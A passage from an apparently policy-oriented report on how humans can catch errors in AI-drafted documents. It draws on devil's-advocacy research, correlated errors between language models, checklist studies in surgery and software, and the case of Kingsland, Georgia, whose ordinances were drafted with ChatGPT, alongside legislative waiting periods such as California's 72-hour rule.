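David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared some of these methods in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). They had groups of business students recommend a strategy for a company. In some groups, half of the members made a proposal and the other half criticised it. In others, the second half had to present an opposing plan built on contrary assumptions. The remaining groups talked until they agreed. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions from both kinds of conflict more highly than those of the consensus groups, and the opposing plans brought out better assumptions than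 the criticism did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again, which may explain why offices seldom adopt the other methods without being told to.

Charles Schwenk pooled the results of the experiments available by 1990 in a meta-analysis and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's unchallenged advice. The advantage of an opposing plan was less clear, so a full rival plan may not be worth the extra work if somebody can criticise the first one well.

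It also seems to matter whether critics believe what they argue. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared people who sincerely held a minority view with people assigned to argue one. Groups came up with more original solutions when the dissent was sincere. In a related experiment, an assigned devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed, perhaps because they felt they had considered the other side. Team B's members were sincere, so they may have been good at making the agencies think even though their verdict was predictable.

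All of these studies scored the quality of decisions or the ideas people had. None counted the errors people found in a document, so the studies are better evidence for using dissent when a minister chooses a policy than when an aide checks the figures behind it.

### AI devil's advocates in group decisions

An AI told to object is an assigned devil's advocate, and Nemeth's results give some reason to expect little from it. The most recent trial was more encouraging. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each member knew some facts the others did not, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI followed the discussion, summarised it, prompted quiet members,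 and argued for an alternative when people seemed to agree too fast. The AI did not have the candidates' ratings.

Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (33%) unanimously chose the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 (57%) did, and the result was identical whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the devil's advocate, because the same AI did all three jobs. The gain is also harder to interpret because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the AI were far more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may have come from persuading the one member who disagreed, whereas a devil's advocate is supposed to challenge agreement.

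Two smaller studies looked at the devil's advocate more directly. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues reported in 2024 that an AI arguing against another AI's recommendation showed promise in helping groups judge when to rely on that recommendation. Someone signing an AI draft has to make a similar judgment. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said the AI's objections made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But the effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior member doubted that it justified the effort. An office could still try this in meetings where officials rarely contradict their director, since an AI can object without risking a career.

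### How often AI drafters make the same mistake

In 1976 a panel of experts took 12 weeks to produce a rival draft. Language models can now write three versions of a report in minutes, for a few dollars at most. A signer could read only the points on which the versions differ. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) similarly proposes using disagreement between models to pick out answers for human review. But the signer would miss every error that the drafts share, so this method, like adding a second reviewer, depends on the errors being different.

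Comparing rival drafts from different models works well for catching invented sources. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten mostly small models for academic references and looked up the results. Titles given by only one model matched a real publication 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles given by two models and 95.6% for those given by three or more. Models rarely invent the same title, so agreement suggests that a source exists, though it may still not support the claim. Agreement is weaker evidence for names that follow an obvious pattern. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of AI-written software, found that 55% of the invented module names had each been produced by more than one model.

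When models get a fact or a judgment wrong, they agree with each other much more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of their 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91%.

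Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98% of those questions. Voting discards that correct answer, whereas a signer who investigates each disagreement might find it. But that would take a lot of work, because the models were split on 205 of the 305 questions.

Forecasts, which are closer to cost estimates, show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared predictions by three older models from different companies on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. Some correlation is unavoidable, since every forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, but Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

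*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) has the clearest measurement of shared errors in newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better, and were right 91% to 93% of the time. Two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. This implies that when one was wrong, another was wrong too about 60% of the time. The table applies that rate to two drafts that each make 100 yes-or-no judgments and get eight wrong.

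| Share of the first draft's errors that the second repeats | Points on which they differ | First draft's errors found by checking only those points |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (independent errors) | 15 | 7.4 of 8 |
| 30% | 11 | 5.6 of 8 |
| 60% | 6 | 3.2 of 8 |

The more errors two drafts share, the less they disagree, so a less reliable comparison looks more reassuring to the signer. The 60% row is probably too pessimistic for figures. Two wrong models must agree when a question has only two possible answers, but they can arrive at different amounts when they miscalculate a cost.

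Asking one model for several drafts helps least, because it often repeats the same wrong answer, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found. Adding a model from another developer does not reliably help either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different model family did not share fewer errors with the model it was compared with. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models look for 150 planted errors. One review by the drafting model and one by an outside model found 57% of them, while two reviews by the drafting model found 43%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better model rather than a different one.

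Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small, weaker ones. On one of two sets of questions, a group that mixed both kinds had the most accurate majority vote, but on the other it did slightly worse than GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A signer who uses disagreements only to decide what to check might benefit in both cases, but would also get many more false alarms. To choose drafters, an office can have several models redo twenty old reports whose errors it already knows, then count how many errors each pair shares.

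AI also makes it easy to repeat the selection problem of 1976, because it can produce many drafts with little effort. An official who wants a project approved can generate ten cost estimates and send the minister the two lowest, which will appear to confirm each other. Telling a model to argue that the estimates are too low would also produce a one-sided argument. The office should fix the question and the number of drafts in advance, and keep every draft.

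### Three drafts of a cost estimate

Suppose a ministry wants to replace the boilers in 400 schools with heat pumps. It gives three models from different developers the same folder, which contains a price list from 2021 and a later notice that prices have since risen by 30%.

| | Drafts A and B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|
| Number of schools | 400 | 400 |
| Price per school | £120,000 | £156,000 |
| Total | £48 million | £62.4 million |

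Taking the majority figure would give £48 million. Averaging the three drafts would give £52.8 million, which doesn't correspond to any price in the folder. An aide who compares the inputs sees that the drafts differ only on the price per school, opens the list and the notice, and finds within ten minutes that C is right and the other two overlooked the increase. If the ministry had ordered only drafts A and B, the estimates would have matched and it would have had no reason to check them.

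Draft C is still too low because sixty of the schools need a stronger electricity connection at £200,000 each, which adds £12 million and brings the total to £74.4 million. The folder contains nothing about this, so all three drafts leave it out and comparing them can't reveal the omission. A neighbouring region finished a similar programme for about £186,000 per school, including connections. A drafter who worked only from that region's accounts would also have arrived at £74.4 million, and the £12 million gap between that figure and Draft C would have led the aide to ask what the folder was missing. The ministry would gain more from giving one drafter those accounts than from adding a fourth model that reads the same folder.

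## Checklists: surgery, software inspection and peer review

All three AI drafts of the heat-pump estimate left out the cost of stronger electricity connections. An office that has made this mistake once can add the connection cost to a checklist, so that the next reviewer will look for it even if the draft never mentions it. A checklist can expose omissions, but only if people carry out each check instead of just ticking the box. The best-known case of a checklist that seemed to save lives comes from hospitals, as does a much larger study in which similar lists made little difference.

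### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania tried a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the surgeon says how much blood the patient may lose, and a nurse confirms that nobody has left a sponge or needle inside. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients operated on before the hospitals introduced the list with 3,955 operated on afterwards.

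From July 2010, Ontario made its hospitals report publicly how often they used such a list, which gave them a strong reason to adopt one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, half from a three-month period before each hospital adopted its list and half from a period after.

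| | Before the checklist | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight hospitals: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The margin of error is consistent with a reduction in deaths of up to about 20%, well short of the halving in the eight hospitals. Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, since about 60% went home the same day, but that explains little of the difference in results. Among those who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%.

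One likely explanation is that many teams in Ontario did not really use the list. The hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The province did not require team training, whereas each of the eight hospitals had a local leader, lectures or other guidance for staff, and a visit from the researchers. Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients with a complete checklist, but staff may be more likely to skip items when a patient arrives close to death, which would exaggerate the benefit.

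The original study may also have overstated the effect. It had no comparison group, so other changes in those months could have contributed, and people often work more carefully when they know someone is measuring the results. Haynes and colleagues found that the improvement remained significant after they adjusted for whether an observer was in the room, but the teams knew about the study even when no observer was present.

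Results from individual hospitals suggest that the listed steps helped, but that something else did too. At one hospital, staff usually failed to give antibiotics on time before the checklist was introduced. The share of patients who received them on time then rose from 30% to 96%, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. At another, 94% of patients already received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked, and this share did not change. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, perhaps because of the new team briefings or the extra attention.

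In 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues published a stronger test, a trial in two Norwegian hospitals that introduced the checklist to different surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist can evidently reduce complications, but a rule that staff must complete it and their own reports that they did are little evidence that it is working in a particular place.

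### Reading a specification with three kinds of help

Software engineers have tested checklists on documents. A requirements specification describes what a program must do before anyone writes it, so an ambiguous or missing rule can cause trouble later, as it can in a regulation. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had 48 graduate students look for faults in two specifications. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*).

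One document, which described a system that monitors water levels in a steam plant, contained 42 known faults. The other, which described a car's cruise control, contained 26. The researchers planted none of these faults. Readers worked alone for two hours and then met in teams of three to combine their findings.

Every reader received a description of the kinds of fault to look for, and some received nothing else. Others also received a general checklist, with questions such as "Are the goals of the system defined?" In the remaining teams, each reader followed a different step-by-step procedure. One reader listed every piece of data mentioned in the overview, looked it up in a later section and checked that its units and permitted values were consistent. Another looked for sequences of events that would get no response from the system, or two conflicting responses.

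| Average share of faults a team found | No checklist | General checklist | Specific procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water levels | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water levels | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

The general checklist never helped, and the professionals did significantly worse with it than without it, although each of their averages comes from only two teams. The procedures raised the share of faults found from 35% to 51% among students and from 21% to 38% among professionals, even though the researchers estimated that these procedures covered only about half of the faults the checklist covered.

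Porter and Votta note that a checklist does not make readers perform "specific, auditable tasks". A reader can consider whether the goals are clear, decide that they probably are, and move on. A reader who has to list every piece of data leaves a list that others can check, and making it forces them to notice an item that appears only in the overview. But the readers in these teams also had different jobs, whereas the checklist readers all had the same one. Some of the gain may have come from dividing the questions among readers, which also seemed the best way to organize several approvers.

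The team meetings produced no net gain. The professionals found about 5% of the faults for the first time in their meetings, but the team's final report left out nearly 7% that somebody had already found alone. An office that combines several reviewers' lists should keep every item until somebody has checked it against the sources.

### Replications that disagree

Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio independently repeated the experiment in 1997 with the original materials (*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*). They found no advantage for the procedures but confirmed that meetings did not help. They also struggled to apply the materials in a setting with different cultures and skills, so the procedures may work only for readers who understand the notation and have practised the steps.

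Later research on a related method is also mixed. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads as someone who will use the document, such as a tester. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, pooled the available experiments and found that teams using this method on requirements documents did better than teams with no method but worse than teams with a checklist. He also found strong signs of researcher bias, so there is reason to discount large effects in this field, especially when people test a method they designed.

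General checklists have a mixed record. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers found about 35% of a program's defects with a checklist and 43% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, a checklist helped undergraduates identify more problems and halved their false alarms. In *Evaluating the effects of automated test results, model solutions and checklists*, none of these aids significantly improved students' judgments of the code they reviewed, but students spent the least time reviewing when they had no aid.

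These results suggest that giving reviewers a list of broad questions doesn't reliably help. Specific procedures look more promising, but an office should try them on its own documents before relying on them.

### Telling reviewers which danger to look for

A single sentence of instruction can sometimes produce most of the improvement in a review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional software developers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two planted security flaws. One wrote a user's unencrypted password to an error log, and the other protected stored passwords with a method that attackers can break.

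The researchers told some participants only to review the code and told the rest to look for security problems. Some of the second group also got a checklist, either a realistic one with 22 questions or a tailored one with seven questions that all applied to this code. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the two flaws, and the software warned participants who left any question unanswered.

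| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 questions | 46% | 68% |

The instruction made a large difference, and neither checklist significantly improved on it. More than half of the people with a checklist still missed the password in the log, although a question on their list pointed to it. The short checklist did no better on that flaw, so length was not the main problem. Some participants who missed a flaw said they had lacked the knowledge to recognise it, and a question about outdated methods won't help a reader who doesn't know which methods are outdated.

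In the flight simulator study described earlier, telling people to verify an automated aid's prompts had no effect. The instruction to look for security problems may have worked better because it named a kind of error that reviewers had not been thinking about. Several reviewers who missed the flaws without it said they had been concentrating on other things, such as the structure of the code. Asking reviewers of an AI draft to "look for findings stated more broadly than in the original study" should therefore help more than asking them to "check carefully". Braz and colleagues did not measure whether people who looked for security problems missed more faults of other kinds, so an office that gives such instructions should ask different reviewers to look for different kinds of error.

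### Errors planted in medical manuscripts

Scientific journals rely on experts to catch errors in long technical texts before an editor accepts the texts. In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn reported a test of this process. They took a paper that the *BMJ*, a medical journal, had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who reviewed it noticed an average of two. Reviewers did no better when the journal hid the authors' names or when it asked reviewers to sign their reports.

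Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger experiment at the same journal and published its full results on error detection in 2008. They sent 607 reviewers three papers about medical trials, each with nine major and five minor errors. Between the first and second papers, some reviewers attended a workshop, others received self-study materials, and the rest had no training.

Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. On the second paper, which followed the training, trained reviewers found about three errors and untrained reviewers about two. By the third paper, roughly six months later, the advantage had disappeared. Brief training may therefore improve an office's reviews for a while, but the office would have to repeat it.

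These experts noticed only about 30% of the major errors, while the best AI critics described earlier found about 70% of the errors planted in other papers. The comparison is a little unfair to the human reviewers, because journals don't ask for a complete list of errors. A reviewer who discovers that a trial assigned patients to treatments in a biased way may not bother to mention lesser faults. Still, many reviewers missed even that error, including more than 60% of those who did not recommend rejecting the paper. A signer therefore can't assume that an expert who raised two objections to an AI draft has found most of its problems.

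### Items that nobody can complete unread

None of these experiments tested checklists on AI drafts. The closest evidence described earlier is Ghosh and colleagues' experiment on AI-written texts, in which questions about an assumption or a possible failure did no better than a plain button. The older research suggests how to write checklist items that are harder to tick without reading.

A reviewer can't honestly complete the checklist item "Open five cited sources and record what each says" without opening the sources, and anyone can test the record by opening one of them. "Content reviewed for accuracy" records only the reviewer's opinion, and a reviewer can tick it in a second without checking anything. Suppose a draft cites 40 sources and misreports six. Checking five sources at random takes about 25 minutes and has a 58% chance of including at least one of the six.

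| Item that can be ticked unread | Item that requires an act | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Content reviewed for accuracy | Open five cited sources and copy the sentence that supports each claim | Invented or misreported sources |
| Figures checked | Recalculate the total in the summary from the main table | Wrong or outdated figures |
| All relevant issues covered | Before opening the draft, name three issues, then give the page that deals with each | Omissions |
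| Consistent with government policy | Write down who would pay more and who would pay less, and show this to the minister | Policy choices that the minister never made |

Even the better items can fail. A reviewer who is allowed to choose the five sources will probably choose short, familiar ones, so somebody else should pick them or they should be picked at random. A reviewer in a hurry could also ask a chatbot to fill in the record. Requiring an exact quotation and a page number makes this easier to catch, because a colleague can search the source for the quotation. A reviewer may also open the right page without understanding it, like the developers who did not know that a method was outdated.

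The surgical checklist has both kinds of item. To confirm that the sponge count is complete, someone has to count the sponges, and the count will not match if one is missing. When asked whether it has any concerns, the team can more easily say "no" by reflex, but it answers aloud, so a colleague who knows better can object. An official who fills in a form alone has no colleague listening, so a written record matters more in an office than in an operating theatre.

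A list of demanding items also has to be short. If the four in the right-hand column take 50 minutes in total, an office that handles 30 drafts a week needs 25 hours of reviewers' time each week. It can reduce that by using the list only for drafts that commit money or change somebody's rights. It can also record which item caught each error. An item that has caught nothing in a hundred drafts may concern a rare but serious mistake, or reviewers may be completing it without looking.

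### Oregon's guide to human review

A current example is the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a two-page guide to how employees should review AI output. In its main example, a low-risk internal document that affects nobody's rights, the reviewer concentrates on names, dates, amounts, thresholds, citations and conclusions, and must "scan the output and verify critical facts that would cause harm if wrong". Before releasing the text, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me", and be comfortable with that.

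The best part of this advice is that it names the kinds of fact to check, which helps for the same reason that telling developers to look for security problems did. Concentrating on harmful mistakes also makes sense when a reviewer has only ten minutes. But the reviewer decides which facts are critical and doesn't have to record which ones they verified or where. Logging reviews and auditing the log are both optional. Reviewers can often satisfy the requirement just by sending the document, signing it or closing a support ticket.

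This makes the rule easy to follow and compliance almost impossible to measure. Every document an employee sends counts as reviewed, so a department could report 100% compliance without knowing whether anyone had opened a source. Ontario's hospitals at least had to count the operations in which they used their checklist. The closing statement may make some people stop and think, but asking the *BMJ*'s reviewers to sign their reports did not help them find more errors.

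The guide also directs reviewers to facts and conclusions that appear in the text, so it doesn't prompt them to look for what the AI left out. Oregon requires more detailed review rules and concrete safeguards for higher-risk uses, but the guide leaves agencies to write them. An agency could start by replacing the instruction to scan. Reviewers would instead list the three facts that would do the most harm if wrong, say where they confirmed each, and name one thing the reader needs to know that the draft omits. At five minutes for each of the four entries, this takes 20 minutes, which is too long for a routine meeting summary but reasonable for a memo that will decide who gets a grant.

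## Time to read before a vote: Kingsland's ordinances and California's 72-hour rule

A reviewer can open five sources or recalculate a total only if the text arrives before the decision. Some legislatures guarantee time for such checks by forbidding a vote until a bill has been available for about three days. In Kingsland, Georgia, the council voted four days to eleven weeks after ChatGPT produced the drafts, and still approved errors that other people found later.

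### Laws from a free ChatGPT account

In autumn 2026, the journalist Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for transcripts of the chatbot sessions used in writing their laws. Some refused, and a handful sent a few screenshots. Lee Spell has managed Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people, since 2014. He sent his entire history of 1,974 sessions. Hsieh published the results in *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, 2026).

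On 23 December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT DeKalb County's proposed data centre rules and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. The council passed the resulting ordinance 3–0 in March. Before the vote, one member said they didn't know who had put it together but called it "really good work". Nobody told the council before its votes that AI had written the texts, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026).

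| Text | Time with ChatGPT | Time until the vote | Error found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre ordinance | Under a minute for the first draft | 76 days | Refers to a zoning district that Kingsland doesn't have |
| Rules and fees on water backflow | About three minutes | Two weeks | Charges a one-time fee every year |
| Anti-discrimination policy | One prompt | Four days | None reported |

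The council passed the anti-discrimination policy with only the contact details changed. The backflow rules, which are meant to keep dirty water out of clean pipes, began with a single request. ChatGPT offered to turn its draft into a full ordinance, then to add a fee resolution and a staff guide, and Spell answered "yes" each time, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). The city's water superintendent later said that a $25 annual fee should have been a single charge and did not recognise another of the fees, according to Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026).

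Spell maintains that he and his colleagues review every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text unchanged if it needs no editing. An unchanged text may still have been read. But Guillaud (2026) reports in *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* that when Hsieh asked what some terms in another resolution referred to, Spell replied that one would have to ask ChatGPT, which suggests that he had not checked them.

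### What the council lacked

Lack of time probably mattered less than the fact that nobody had the job of making simple checks. A council member could have searched the zoning code for "heavy industrial" in a minute, or phoned the water superintendent about the fees. Kingsland has a small staff, and Spell often does work that would otherwise go to an in-house lawyer, so the person who obtained the draft was also its main reviewer.

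The council also didn't know where the text came from. The reference to the missing district may have been copied from DeKalb, whose rules mention an industrial district called M-2. DeKalb County (2026) was still considering a substitute version of those rules in late January, a month after Spell copied them. A member who knew this could have compared Kingsland's draft with the newer version. Knowing that AI had written most of the draft might have helped less, since the experiments on labels give little reason to expect that members would have read it more carefully.

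The most serious mistake was in how the city passed the ordinance, not in its text. Georgia law requires a public hearing before a zoning decision, and Kingsland did not hold one, though Spell argues it may not have been necessary. He learned of the problem in April, a month after the vote, at a meeting with Emily Floore of the conservation group St. Marys Riverkeeper. Later that day he asked ChatGPT to reword an email to her so that it would not sound as if the city had broken the law. The city then apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and acknowledged it needed to work out how the ordinance fitted its zoning rules, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). The council later rescinded the ordinance.

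Outsiders had more influence on the next decision. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman, Kirk Tovey, asked the city to rezone land for an industrial park that could include data centres. Lee (2026), in *The Tide*, found the request in an agenda that the zoning board had posted at least ten days before its meeting. The Current GA (2026) reported that the commander of a nearby submarine base urged the city to wait, and that Tovey withdrew the request before any vote. The two cases are not directly comparable, because a plan for nearly 700 acres attracts more attention than a set of definitions. Still, publication gave the base commander and local residents a chance to object before the city made its decision.

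### What starts the clock, and how legislators avoid it

| Rule | What starts the clock | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|
| California: 72 hours | Publication of the final text online | The governor, in a declared emergency, with two-thirds of the house voting |
| US House: 72 hours | The text becomes available to members | A majority of the House |
| New York: three legislative days | The final text is on members' desks or screens | The governor alone |

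California voters adopted the 72-hour rule in 2016 through Proposition 54, which amended the state constitution. Its supporters wanted to stop legislators from replacing a bill's contents shortly before the vote. Micheli (2024), in *Can Proposition 54 and the 72-house in Print Rule Be Waived?*, explains that an emergency must involve disaster or extreme danger to people or property, such as a flood or an enemy attack, so a political deadline does not count. The rule also exempts constitutional amendments proposed by the legislature.

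Legislators have disagreed about the rule's wording. In June 2017 the Assembly passed 95 bills that it had amended less than 72 hours earlier, according to one of the measure's sponsors. The Assembly held that the rule covers only a bill's final passage, so the first house to vote doesn't have to wait. The Senate agreed with this reading but decided to wait anyway. Capitol Weekly's *‘Final form’ and the 72-hour rule* notes that the legislature had no definition of "final form", and that older California measures with similar waiting periods specify that they apply in each house.

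People have also disputed when the 72 hours begin. In August 2018, legislators rewrote a bill to abolish cash bail and gave the new text to the Assembly's clerk on a Friday. The public could not read it until Monday, the day the Assembly passed it. Supporters said the 72 hours had begun on Friday. In CalMatters' *Bail reform bill stretches the 72-hour notice law*, the columnist Dan Walters wrote that the timing might satisfy the rule's wording but violated its purpose.

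According to Micheli (2025), in *How Is a Bill ‘In Print’ When It Will Be Amended*, both houses now publish amendments on the day they receive them. One bill from 2022 appeared online on the morning of 27 August, two days before the Assembly formally adopted its amendments. Legislators could vote on 30 August if the 72 hours ran from publication, but would have had to wait until 1 September, after the session ended, if they ran from adoption. Counting from publication is reasonable if members vote on the published text, because the public still gets the full 72 hours.

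The US House can avoid its 72-hour rule more easily. Before most major bills, the majority passes a resolution that sets the terms of debate, and this resolution can also waive the rule or add late amendments. In December 2020, members voted on a 5,593-page spending and pandemic relief package on the day they received it.

In New York, the governor can send a "message of necessity", which states why a bill needs an immediate vote. The state's highest court has declined to judge whether the reasons are good enough. In January 2013 the legislature used such a message to pass a gun law within about a day of its introduction. Critics soon noticed that the law's limit on ammunition magazines did not exempt police officers, and the governor's office said that an exemption would be added. Police unions would very likely have noticed the omission before the vote if they had been given three days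 to read the bill.

### Evidence that waiting changes anything

There seems to be no study that counts the errors in bills before and after a legislature adopted a waiting period. The closest research concerns the comment periods for draft US federal regulations, which usually last a month or more. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 regulations and almost 1,700 comments, and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. Publishing a draft can therefore change it, but the study measured influence, not error correction, and 72 hours is much shorter than a comment period.

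Waiver counts show only whether legislators obey a rule. California had used its emergency exception once by June 2024, for two pandemic spending bills on 16 March 2020, which suggests that requiring a declared emergency and a two-thirds vote makes a waiver hard to get. But legislators still finish some bills as late as they can. *Chart of 72-Hour Bills in the California Legislature* (Micheli, 2024) lists 110 bills from 2018 to 2024 that were subject to the rule on the last day of the session, between 10 and 25 a year. There is no matching count from before the rule, so the list can't show whether last-minute changes became rarer. A researcher could check whether these 110 bills needed corrections the following year more often than bills that had been public for longer.

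The remaining evidence is opinion or anecdote. After the first year of California's rule, observers told CapRadio (2017) that it had made the legislature more accountable but should also have covered earlier votes. In Statesboro, Georgia, nobody signed up to speak when the council held a hearing on its data centre ordinance on an election night. Some members asked for another hearing two weeks later, and opponents came to that one, according to the Statesboro Herald. The council still approved the ordinance. In Kingsland, Arkansas, a different Kingsland, an ordinance needs three readings, and residents started a petition against a proposal for building permits. The council postponed the proposal for more research, and later postponed it again for a lawyer's review, according to the Cleveland County Herald's *Kingsland Tables Permit Ordinance Again*.

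### Time for the signer or time for outsiders

A waiting period can expose errors by giving legislators, who are the signers here, time to read the text themselves and people outside the legislature time to read it and object. New York's constitution requires only that bills be placed on members' desks, while California's also requires that they be published online.

The few cases available suggest that time for outsiders to read a bill matters more than time for legislators. If 300 bills are waiting for a vote in the last three days of a session, and each takes 15 minutes to read, a legislator would need 75 hours to read them all, which is more than the 72 available even without sleep. A water engineer or a tenants' group has to read only the bill that affects them, and already knows what it should contain. In Kingsland, the council praised the ordinance, and a conservation group pointed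 out the missing hearing.

Outsiders will still miss some errors, as they do in fire-alarm oversight generally. A mistaken charge of $25 a year is too small for most households to fight, and the person who recognised it was the city's own superintendent. The officials who will have to apply the text should therefore also receive it during the waiting period. The signers need time too, because an objection is useful only if somebody can check it and postpone the vote. In September 2026, commissioners in Fulton County, Georgia, argued about AI-drafted agenda items before they met to vote, according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026). They could do this because they had the agenda in advance.

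### How AI changes what people can do in 72 hours

A resident with a chatbot can now examine a long bill in an evening. A member of Vermont's legislature, which gives its members no paid staff, told Transformer that she uses AI to condense bills into a few sentences and compare them with other states' laws. A Kingsland resident could have uploaded the draft ordinance and the zoning code and asked which terms did not match. A good model would probably have found the missing district, since AI models are fairly good at spotting contradictions. It would have been less likely to mention the missing hearing unless the resident had also asked what Georgia law requires before such a vote.

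Nobody has measured how much this adds to a waiting period. The law professor Cary Coglianese suggested giving the same draft laws to trained people and to language models and comparing the errors they find. Such a test could also show how many errors each finds in three days.

AI can also produce objections faster than anyone can read them. Ryan Calo, another law professor, fears that agencies will receive so many AI-written comments that they start to ignore all comments, including those from people a proposed rule would affect. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring objectors, as well as AI critics, to quote both the clause and the source that contradicts it. It should also publish the bill in a form that software can read, with the changes to existing law marked.

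If a model can rewrite a bill in under a minute, legislators can also make a large change just before the vote. The reading period should therefore restart whenever the text changes. California's rule does this for final passage because the 72 hours apply to the bill "with any amendments".

### What the delay costs

A three-day delay matters little for most laws but can matter a great deal in a disaster, so a waiting period needs an exception. California's exception is narrow enough to be rarely used, but it doesn't cover urgent bills that concern no physical danger, such as a last-minute deal to keep a measure off the ballot. The waiting itself costs almost no money. *Prop 54*, from the California Legislative Analyst's Office, estimated that the proposition would cost $1 million to $2 million at the start and about $1 million a year, mainly for recording meetings and storing the videos.

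The more common objection is that waiting helps lobbyists. According to KPBS, opponents of Proposition 54 argued that three days would let interest groups organise against bills and would make compromises harder to reach. Walters thought legislative leaders rushed the bail bill because they feared its opponents would use the time to win over wavering members. The findings on federal regulations also suggest that businesses make better use of a public draft than other people do.

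But secrecy doesn't keep lobbyists out. DeSmog's *Georgia County Puts Off Key Data Center Vote After Public Backlash* (2025) reports that representatives of at least three data centre projects in Coweta County, Georgia, tried to weaken clauses that later disappeared from a draft ordinance. DeSmog's *How Data Center Developers Staked Their Claim in Rural Georgia* (2026) reports that the county's administrator denied developers had been free to write the rules. Whatever their influence, they were involved before the vote, so a waiting period helps them less than it helps residents, who often have no other chance to see the text.

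For real emergencies, a legislature could pass a bill at once but have it expire after 30 days unless members vote for it again. The public would then have a month to find errors, although some of the bill's money might already be spent.
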